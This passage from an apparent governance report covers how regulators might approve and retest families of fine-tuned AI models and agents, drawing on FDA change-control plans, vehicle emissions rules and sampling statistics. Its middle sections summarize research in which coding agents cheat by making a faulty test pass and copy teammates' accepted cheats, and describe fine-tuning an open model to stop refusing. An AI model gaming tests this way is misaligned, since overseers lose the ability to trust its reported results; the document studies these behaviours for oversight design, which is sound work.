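The two reductions still need tests. With a lower cap, the agent might spend the whole amount on morning appointments and leave afternoon patients without interpreters. Without the room tool, it might assume a room is free when it isn't.

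Rejecting the newer model makes sense even if it scores better on every published test, because it may use the same tools differently and the existing evidence comes from the old model. The overseer could have named two versions at the start and required full tests on both. An envelope that allowed "the latest version" would let the model's maker change what the approval covers without consulting anyone.

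The interpreter change is the easiest to miss because the firm did not make it, and the tool's name and the agent's configuration file stay the same. To catch such changes, the firm needs a contract that requires the agency to announce them, and it could also make and cancel a test booking every week.

### When approved systems work together

A second department might install an identical copy of the scheduling agent. Each copy stays within its own envelope, but together they can spend $1,000 a day. If a patient has cardiology and physiotherapy appointments both at ten o'clock, each agent may detect the clash and move its own appointment to eleven. They could repeat this several times, and every move would be reversible and use an approved tool.

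Approval of the parts of a combined system may not extend to the whole, because the evidence for each part depends on assumptions about what surrounds it. A test of one system covers a certain range of inputs. If another system supplies those inputs, a change to that system can move them outside the tested range.

Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own conformity assessment and performs acceptably alone, and the hospital's information system passes results between them:

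- System A estimates a patient's risk of death within 30 days, or of major complications, before an operation. Physicians use the score to plan the surgery.
- System B monitors vital signs during the operation and suggests how much anaesthetic to give. It is more cautious with patients whom System A has rated as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients in System A's high-risk class and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that staff get fewer false alarms.
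- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of System C's estimate that a patient will deteriorate.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change control plan covers the update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification under the AI Act. But a given score now means something different. Systems B and C may receive combinations of scores and patients that their vendors never tested, and System C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

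In a hypothetical example, System C treats a risk of 10% or more as high. The old version of System A overestimated a 78-year-old patient's risk at 12%, so System C used tight thresholds. The new version correctly estimates 8%, so System C switches to loose thresholds. Its vendor tested these mainly on younger patients, whose vital signs change differently before a crisis. The more accurate score could make this patient's care less safe, because the alarm may now come too late and System D, which relies on System C's estimate, may suggest sending the patient home.

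The law gives little guidance on such chains. Schnurr points out that it isn't obvious where in the chain the substantial modification occurs or how to divide responsibility among the vendors and the hospital. The hospital is the only party that sees all four systems, so it may have to use its contracts to require vendors to notify it of changes.

A plan for System A could include a limit on its effect on other systems. Before release, the vendor would run the old and new versions on the same past patients' records and count how many patients change risk class. If more than, say, 2% do, or if the changes concentrate in one age group, the vendors of Systems B and C would have to retest before the hospital installs the update.

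If each of the four systems has three approved versions, separate testing covers 12 versions, but the hospital could combine them into 3⁴ = 81 different chains. Testing all 81 is probably impractical. The overseer could approve a short list of combinations and require the hospital to make all the version changes together when it switches between them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also influence each other by example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on whether agents copy each other's cheating. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Most ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and later experiments repeated the main conditions on other models.

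Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and required them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

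Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without the sentence and with an empty record.

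Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted had a larger effect: 94% of agents that saw one cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating rates also varied by model. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9% with none. The increase for gpt-5.6-terra was smaller, from 17% to 58%, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Catching a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, and that the record also shows them a method that works, which would explain why some copy a rejected cheat.

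An honest agent's warning about the faulty test was less effective when it came after the record already showed the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when the record had no labels.

Two further experiments concern memory. In the first, agents finished one problem and then received another with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In the second, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore be a useful limit, even if the agents keep written notes.

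Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no code had an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. In these networks, cheating did not carry over to the second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

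All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results therefore don't show how often cheating would begin in a working hospital system, but they do show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how much it will cheat in a team. For a family that includes teams, the protocol should require testers to plant a rule violation in the shared record and measure how many agents copy it.

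### What counts as a change that requires retesting

IMDA recommends that organisations define triggers for a change review. These include technical changes, such as a new model or a modified tool, as well as a new business context, worse performance and new legal requirements. The depth of the review depends on the risk. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may get a light review. Material changes, such as a model update or more autonomy, may need a full review, and critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

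This grading is sensible for most purposes, but prompt changes do not always belong in the lightest group. One sentence led 30 of Vaid's 68 single agents to cheat. It was a factual remark about how the system accepted code, and a reviewer could easily have called it a refinement. Any new wording should at least get a short automatic test.

Singapore's framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. The framework sets no pass marks for retests. MDDI, the country's digital ministry, says in its notice *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that IMDA is developing separate guidelines on testing agents.

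The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for agents, in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser reports that the scheme has more than 50 controls, annual audits and quarterly technical retests. Regular retests catch changes that nobody reported, but if a vendor replaces the model the day after a retest, the next scheduled retest is almost three months away.

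AIUC's advice to regulators is more specific about changes. Its *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists events that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including near misses, newly discovered abilities, and changes to the model, prompts, tools, permissions, memory, approval thresholds, number of customers or intended use. AIUC prefers retesting only the affected parts if the bank can show that the rest is unaffected. A change that takes the agent outside its "approved operating envelope" should reopen the decision to use it. These are recommendations to the board, not conditions of an AIUC-1 certificate, but they would make a good first draft of the hospital firm's list.

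Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data flows to submit for certification. AIUC also writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Its founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would pay for failures. That incentive is real, but a hospital should still check that the certificate names the model version and tools it plans to use.

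By contrast, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is guidance without a direct route to certification, as Zeltser points out, so there is no NIST certificate that a change to an agent could invalidate. An overseer who relies on the framework has to write the retest triggers into the approval.

### Limits on permissions and limits on behaviour

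Permissions are much easier to verify than behaviour. To check that the scheduling agent can't spend more than $500 a day, a tester tries to spend $501 and sees whether the payment system refuses. If the software works, the limit holds for every model and every prompt.

Checking that an agent stays within a behavioural limit requires many trials and still leaves some doubt. If the agent makes no improper bookings in 300 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. For an agent that makes 10,000 bookings a month, that would be up to 100 improper bookings a month.

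But a permission covers every use of a tool, including harmful ones. The agents in Vaid's experiments could only list, read and write files, run the visible tests and submit their work, and those tools were enough for cheating. Making the test files read-only would have stopped agents from editing them, but not from writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. In a trial that IMDA ran with Google and other Singapore agencies, an agent filled in social assistance applications as instructed, but in a significant number of cases it included unnecessary personal details. The scheduling agent could likewise follow every rule about tools and money and still give the best appointments to patients who write in fluent English.

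An agent's permissions also don't determine its purpose. Schnurr considers a general assistant that gains tools and the ability to plan, then contributes to a high-risk activity that nobody explicitly deployed it for. An assistant with access to staff files and email, for example, might begin to compare candidates for promotion. The AI Act's rule on changes of purpose fits this case poorly because it assumes that someone decides to make the change.

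The overseer can use permissions to limit how much damage the agent could do, and then decide how much behavioural testing the remaining potential harm justifies. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests in a similar way. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer because staff can reverse any mistake. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It has no role in the last 10%, such as security changes. For the scheduling agent, a monthly review of sampled logs might be enough if the worst it could do is book the wrong room, but the risk of delaying a cancer appointment would justify several hundred test cases before every release.

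## Testing a family through some of its members

The hospital firm can run automatic tests on every new version, but clinicians and safety specialists don't have time to examine every version closely. The overseer therefore has to judge most of the family from a few members. It could choose them at random, look for the ones most likely to be dangerous, or give every version a short test and examine only some closely.

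### Random samples

Suppose the overseer draws n variants at random from a large family, reviews each in depth and finds no faults. If a share p of the family is faulty, each draw has a 1 − p chance of picking a sound variant, and the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the overseer sets that chance to 5%:

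(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 60 reviews find no faults, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 4.9% of the variants are faulty. With 300 clean reviews, the limit falls to about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean reviews gives nearly the same limits. If one of the 60 reviews finds a fault, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

The formula assumes that a review catches every fault. If reviewers catch only 80% of faulty variants, the limit for 60 clean reviews rises from 4.9% to about 6.1% (4.9% / 0.8). The formula also assumes that the family is much larger than the sample, which is not true of the firm's forty versions. To be 95% confident that at most one of the forty is faulty, the overseer would need 31 clean reviews. To be equally confident that none is faulty, it would need 38, so random sampling saves very little work here, though it would save a lot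 in a family of thousands.

The calculation doesn't hold if the firm chooses the sample. A firm with 600 variants, 60 of them faulty, could submit 60 good ones, and even an honest firm will tend to offer the versions it has worked on most. The overseer can prevent this by drawing the sample itself, after requiring the firm to register a digital fingerprint of every file.

A random sample of a mixed family may include too few members of a subgroup to support a claim about that subgroup. If 30 of 300 variants write in Spanish, a random sample of 60 will contain about six. If all six pass review, that shows only that fewer than 39% of the Spanish variants are faulty, so a separate claim about them needs a separate sample. The sample also doesn't represent next year's variants, which will be trained on new records and were not in the population it was drawn from.

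For some faults, a low failure rate isn't good enough. In a family of 10,000 variants, almost 100 could still be faulty after 300 clean reviews. That may be tolerable if the fault is clumsy wording, but not if it is a tenfold error in a child's morphine dose. An overseer worried about rare, severe faults does better to look where they are most likely.

### Testing the expected worst

Under US vehicle regulations, a manufacturer divides its cars into test groups before selling them and measures the emissions of selected vehicles from each group. The rules for heavy-duty engines use the term "engine family" for a similar grouping.

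eCFR's *§ 86.1827-01 Test group determination*, part of the online US code of federal regulations, defines which vehicles can form a group. The vehicles must have the same number and arrangement of cylinders and meet the same emission standards. They must also belong to the same durability group, a wider class of vehicles whose emission controls should age in similar ways. Engine sizes may differ by up to 50 cubic inches or 15% of the largest engine, whichever is more, so a 2.0-litre engine can share a group with a 1.2-litre one. A manufacturer that wants a broader group must provide substantial evidence that emissions will be similar and parts equally durable. It must also show that responsibility in a recall will remain clear, and certify every vehicle to the strictest standard that applies to any of them.

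Under eCFR's *§ 86.1828-01 Emission data vehicle selection*, the manufacturer tests the configuration in each group that it expects to have the worst exhaust emissions. The worst vehicle may differ by pollutant. Under the older rules for cold-weather tests, if one vehicle has the highest carbon monoxide emissions and another has the highest hydrocarbon emissions, the manufacturer must test both. For ageing, Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.1822-01 Durability data vehicle selection* similarly calls for the configuration whose emissions are expected to deteriorate most. The manufacturer makes these choices itself, using "good engineering judgment".

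Drug makers use a related method called bracketing when they test how long a medicine keeps. The guideline known as Q1D, published as the European Medicines Agency's *Bracketing and Matrixing designs for Stability Testing of Drug Substances* (2002), gives the example of a product in three strengths and three container sizes:

| Container | 50 mg | 75 mg | 100 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ml | Test | – | Test |
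| 100 ml | – | – | – |
| 500 ml | Test | – | Test |

With three batches of each combination, the maker tests 12 sets of samples instead of 27. If the corners differ, the combinations in between get a shelf life no longer than the least stable corner's. According to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, the international body that writes these guidelines adopted a consolidated version in November 2026, which replaces Q1D.

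Bracketing is valid only if the versions tested are the extremes, and under Q1D the maker has to demonstrate that they are. It can't assume that the largest and smallest containers are the extremes if the amount of medicine in them also varies, because stability may depend on the ratio of surface to volume or on how much moisture gets through the wall. It generally shouldn't use bracketing when the strengths contain different inactive ingredients. Chemists know enough about moisture and surfaces to make these judgments.

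Nobody knows as much about fine-tuned models. Variants with the same description can differ greatly in safety, like the two medical versions of Llama, and Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can change how variants rank. If the firm tested only the adapters with the smallest and largest training sets, the most dangerous one could well be one of those in between. If a ranking of forty variants is no better than chance, a review of the five ranked worst has a 12.5% chance of including the variant that is actually worst.

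Q1D also describes matrixing, in which the maker tests a different subset of samples at each date, and rules it out if earlier data vary widely. By that standard, the safety scores of fine-tuned models often vary too much for shortcuts of this kind.

The overseer may still be able to rank variants by some features. Quantizing to four bits probably does more damage than quantizing to eight, and a higher learning rate changed more answers in both of Usama and Qadir's full fine-tuning comparisons. An agent with permission to read and change records can do at least as much damage as one that can only read them, but it won't necessarily make more mistakes, since an agent may work worse after losing a tool. The overseer should ask for pilot results before accepting any claim about which variant is worst.

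### Building a worst case

If the overseer can't identify the worst member of a family, someone can try to build it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Anyone who downloads such a model can fine-tune it, and OpenAI can't withdraw it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore treats likely modifications by malicious users as part of the risk of release.

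Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

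OpenAI's "High" threshold covered abilities that would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The modified models scored below OpenAI's o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that threshold. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. An internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified models did not reach "High" in either field.

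This is better evidence about misuse than a refusal test on the released version, because it covers variants that outsiders could make later. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and may have overestimated the gap between them and gpt-oss. A more serious limit is that the worst variant a team builds isn't necessarily the worst possible. Someone with a better training method could build a worse one a year later, and the weights would still be in circulation.

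Comparisons with an older model can also become hard to repeat. OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedules o3's removal from the company's public interface for December 11, 2026, so an outside overseer who used it as a comparator would need another way to access it after that.

The hospital firm could use the same approach on a smaller scale. It would train a few versions with the highest learning rate and the messiest records its boundary permits, and review them before the overseer approves the family. These tests would provide little evidence about attackers, but they might expose harm that the permitted settings can cause by accident. They would be less useful for effects as unexpected as emergent misalignment, since the firm has to guess which settings or records are dangerous.

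### Products that recognize the test

Testing the worst member of a family, whether chosen or built for the test, doesn't help if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen exploited this weakness in diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. In the standard US emissions test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that counted as a "defeat device" under US law. It monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, the software ran the emission controls in full. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

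The Environmental Protection Agency's first notice, in September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. Choosing a better test vehicle would not have exposed the fraud, because every affected car had the software and could have passed in the laboratory. Even a random sample of 300 would have falsely indicated that the cars complied. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted to using the software only after regulators rejected its technical explanations and withheld approval of its 2016 models. The agency then added tests under less predictable conditions.

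A language model can produce a similar gap without any fraud, as happened with the models that seemed safe until a prompt resembled their training data. A dishonest firm could also train its variants on the approval questions. The overseer should therefore hold back some of its questions and repeat part of the test on real requests after release.

### A short test for every variant

A quick automatic test of every variant can find a single bad one that a random sample would probably miss, if the test covers the fault. Companies that fine-tune models for customers already run such tests. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes checks of each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If the failures in any category exceed its threshold, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible.

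Microsoft also checks the customer's data before training. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, the fine-tuning service scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, the service simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often the answers are harmful. It stores only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable".

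These checks are a sensible minimum for a company with many customers, but they leave out much of what a hospital needs to test. None of the categories covers missed allergies or wrong doses, and OpenAI itself tells customers to run their own evaluations. Neither guide gives the numerical thresholds, so an overseer can't work out how much a pass proves. Without scores, an overseer also can't tell which variants only just passed.

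Scanning the data can also fail because harmful training examples can look harmless individually. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) proposes an AI auditor that can inspect the dataset, question the model before and after training, and then give the fine-tuning job a risk score. The paper reports that, in tests on eight strong attacks, the auditor can detect harmful fine-tuning before deployment. Comparing the model before and after training is also a good way to look for accidental damage, though an auditor built to find attackers might miss an honest firm's mistakes.

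The screen itself can also change. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one, with the same seed and settings. According to the reply, OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again. One forum post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the hospital firm can guard against it with little effort by running the unchanged reference version through the screen with every batch and investigating if its score changes.

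An overseer can't count on the model's maker to do the screening indefinitely. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027, though Microsoft (2026) was still extending its own service in April. A firm that fine-tunes an open model on its own machines has to build its own screen.

### A test plan for 400 variants

Suppose the firm now serves ten hospitals, with forty versions for each. The numbers in the plan below are invented. An expert review takes five days, and a "serious fault" is one that could injure a patient or help someone injure a patient.

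| Stage | Variants | Tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the boundary | 6, built for the purpose: two risky recipes with three seeds each | Automatic screen and expert review | All six pass |
| Screen | All 400 | 1,000 dangerous requests, 1,000 medication cases and 1,000 questions outside the intended job | Two-point margin on the first two sets, and at most 38 changed decisions on the third |
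| Targeted review | The 20 that look riskiest after the screen | Expert review | No serious fault |
| Random review | 60 of the rest | Expert review | No serious fault |

The variant and the reference version answer the same questions, which makes the two-point margin affordable. Only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails affect the difference. If the variant fails b cases that the reference version passes, and passes c that it fails, then for N cases the difference is (c − b)/N and its standard error is

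√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

Suppose a variant answers 12 dangerous requests that the reference version refused, and refuses 6 that it answered. The difference is −0.6 percentage points with a standard error of 0.42, so the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about −1.4 and the variant passes. If those counts were 20 and 6, the lower end would be −2.4 and the variant would fail. The limit of 38 changed decisions in 1,000 gives 95% confidence that the true share of changed decisions is below 5%.

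A variant that is truly two points worse has about a 2.5% chance of passing one of these comparisons, so if the family contains forty such variants, at least one will probably pass. The firm must also report every attempt, because a developer who keeps retraining a bad variant with new seeds will eventually pass by luck. The questions need regular replacement because a fixed test set becomes less useful with repeated use.

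The overseer picks the 20 variants for targeted review by how close they came to a pass mark and how far their answer probabilities shifted on questions outside the job. Both are measured on the finished variants, so they don't depend on the firm's opinion about which recipe is dangerous. The first stage tests that opinion. If an ordinary variant scores worse than all six versions built to be bad, the firm has misjudged where the extremes are, and the results from those six are weak evidence about the rest of the family.

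Suppose 12 variants fail the screen and the 20 targeted reviews find nothing serious. The overseer then draws 60 of the remaining 368 at random, and all 60 pass. Because the family is finite, the overseer can state the remaining risk as a number of variants. With 95% confidence, at most 16 of the 368 have a serious fault of a kind that the reviewers would have recognized. Reducing that to three would take 194 clean reviews instead of 60. Sixteen may be acceptable if the variants write drafts that a clinician reads and signs, but it would be far too many if they change prescriptions.

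The 86 expert reviews take 430 working days. The original family review adds 90 days, and checking screen results adds two days per variant, for a total of 1,320. Reviewing all 400 variants separately, at 30 days each, would take 12,000. If one of the 60 random reviews finds a serious fault, the firm has to find the cause, add a test for it to the screen and run that test on every variant, rather than just withdraw the faulty one and count the other 59 as clean. The overseer then draws a new random sample.

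## Change-control plans for medical devices

US device makers can get permission for future versions of a product before those versions exist, through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The PCCP is the closest arrangement now in law to the hospital firm's envelope, and its short record gives some evidence of how well such an approval works.

### What Congress allowed

A maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception in section 515C of the federal device statute (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*). A maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorized. The section covers devices with premarket approval or 510(k) clearance, whether or not they use AI. The FDA also accepts plans for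 De Novo devices.

Congress attached few conditions. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't sell a weak product by promising to improve it later. A device with 510(k) clearance must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and notification requirements if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

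Section 515C leaves open how specific a plan has to be. The FDA addresses this for AI devices in non-binding guidance. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), replaced the December 2024 guidance of the same title in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary of the newer version by two lawyers, describes the same three-part plan and six worked scenarios as the 2024 text.

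### What goes into a plan

A plan opens with a description of modifications, which lists each change the maker intends to make and the performance it expects afterwards. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Three kinds are usually suitable:

- retraining on new data of the same type to improve accuracy
- accepting new sources of input, such as another make of scanner, or a limited new input such as the patient's age
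- improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already covers

A plan can't include changes to the device's intended use. The FDA also expects plans to leave out most changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for), because it finds such changes hard to assess in advance.

The description must also specify whether software or a person will carry out each update, how often updates will happen, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. The last point matters most for a family of models. The FDA allows "local" changes, which adapt a device to one clinical site or even one patient, if the plan explains which local conditions justify the difference. Several versions of a device can then be in use at once under one authorization.

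If the hospital firm's software counted as a medical device, a plan could probably cover retraining the cardiology version on each hospital's records. A plan for "any adapter up to a certain rank, for any specialty" would be much harder to fit into a short list of specific changes. None of the six scenarios involves a language model, but Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) reports that the FDA is open to reviewing changes to generative AI through a PCCP.

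The modification protocol is the longest part of most plans because it must cover four subjects for every listed change. Under data management, the maker explains how it will collect new data and keep the test cases away from the people who train the model. The test cases should generally come from different sites than the training data. The retraining section lists which parts of the model may change and what triggers a new round, such as a set amount of new data. The performance evaluation section contains the tests, statistical methods and pass marks. The last section covers installation, notices to users, monitoring and, where applicable, a way to return to the previous version.

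Several details of the protocol would suit the hospital firm's change protocol. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, and checks that features it didn't mean to change have not got worse. A table links every planned change to the methods that apply to it, so a reviewer can see if a change has no test. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. However, a maker that retrained with a new random seed could still argue that the result was a new model and should be tested again.

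In the impact assessment, the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests control those risks. The maker must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose the maker of a skin-lesion tool plans to support new smartphones and to retrain the model on more elderly patients. Each change could pass its own test while the tool performs badly on elderly patients photographed with the new phones, because neither test included such patients.

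### How a maker carries out a change

When a new version is ready, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether its staff followed the protocol exactly. If both are true, it can release the version without asking the FDA. It records the change and the analysis in its quality system, the set of procedures and records that the FDA requires of device makers. It also updates the labelling, tells users what has changed, and gives the version a new identifier if the rules on device identifiers require one.

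One of the FDA's scenarios concerns software that monitors the vital signs of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. A retrained model falls within the plan if it gives significantly fewer false alarms and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's, though the FDA leaves the numbers blank.

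In the second half of the scenario, the maker retrains the model and notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the maker needs a new submission, even if the data and training followed the plan, because the plan doesn't include this claim or any methods for testing predictions.

A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the maker can't follow the protocol. In one scenario, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains the model for a subgroup of patients, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for determining the correct answer) than the protocol specifies. The maker then needs a new submission, however good the new version is. This rule is strict, but a looser one would let makers choose the standard after seeing the results.

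A device changed in breach of its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale. The maker may choose not to make a planned change, or may file an ordinary application for it instead of relying on the plan. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

The FDA does not re-review changes made under a plan. When the maker next applies for something else, it summarizes those changes so that the agency understands the current device. Until then, the main record is in the maker's quality system, so the arrangement depends heavily on that system being sound. The FDA must refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if the maker's manufacturing controls don't meet its rules, and it can withhold a 510(k) clearance if the failings could put patients at serious risk. To that extent, a PCCP involves approving the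 company as well as the product, as the abandoned Pre-Cert pilot would have.

### How many devices have a plan

Most makers of AI devices have not used change-control plans. In a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had an authorized plan, the earliest from the third quarter of 2023 (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher rate among devices from 2024, with plans in 28 of 168 (16.7%).

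The counts cover different periods, but that explains little of the gap. If both counts are right, 28 of the 43 plans date from 2024 and 15 from 2023 and 2025 combined. Uptake outside 2024 would then be 15 of 626 devices, or 2.4%, even though the FDA finalized its guidance at the end of 2024, which should have made plans easier to write afterwards.

The two teams probably counted different sets of devices. Almarie and colleagues describe 168 as a record for one year. If 2023 had fewer than that, at least 459 of Dabek's 794 devices must date from 2025, nearly three times the record. More likely, the FDA's public list was missing some devices from 2024 when Almarie and colleagues consulted it in May 2025. Adding those devices would lower the 16.7%, but not the count of 28 plans. The teams may also have defined a plan differently, though this is a guess. Almarie and colleagues recorded whether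 a PCCP appeared in the FDA's published summary, whereas Dabek's figure is for plans the FDA had authorized, and a summary could mention a plan that the FDA had not authorized. The safest conclusion is that between one in twenty and one in six devices had a plan.

Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible "missed opportunity". They found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that the barriers remain unidentified. One reason may be that the ordinary route is not very slow. The median 510(k) clearance in Almarie and colleagues' sample took 151 days. A maker that expects one significant update every two years might reasonably prefer to wait five months each time rather than write a protocol for changes it may never make. A plan can also complicate the first application, although if the plan has unresolved problems, the maker can withdraw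 it and the FDA may authorize the device alone. A plan should save more time for a firm that retrains forty versions several times a year.

Dabek and colleagues also examined what the public can learn about each plan. About 90% of the plans came with a list of modifications, 83% with a modification protocol, 74% with a plan for notifying users and 72% with an impact assessment. Overall, 72% had all four. These figures measure public disclosure and may understate what the FDA received, since makers can keep trade secrets out of public documents.

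### The Fibresolve update

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a change made under a change-control plan. Fibresolve, from the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, and when a scan is inconclusive the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorized version 1 and its plan in 2024 through the De Novo route.

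Version 1 analyzed only the CT scan, using a convolutional neural network, which interprets an image by combining small local patterns. Version 2 keeps that network and adds a vision transformer, which compares all regions of the scan with one another. The transformer component also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The software combines both components' outputs into one yes-or-no answer. If any of the three extra inputs is missing, it uses version 1 instead.

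This was a bigger change than retraining because it introduced a new type of network and three new inputs. The new component was trained on data from the same development patients as version 1, 63% of whom had the extra measurements. No development patients were included in the test.

IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, 83 with the disease and 217 without. A panel of specialists had settled each diagnosis, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the patients. The plan required version 2 to exceed the thresholds that had applied to version 1, 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears). Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of ten percentage points.

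The table gives the results for all 300 patients and for the 137 with thin-slice diagnostic scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant for. The patient counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
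| 137 with thin-slice scans | Specificity | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) |

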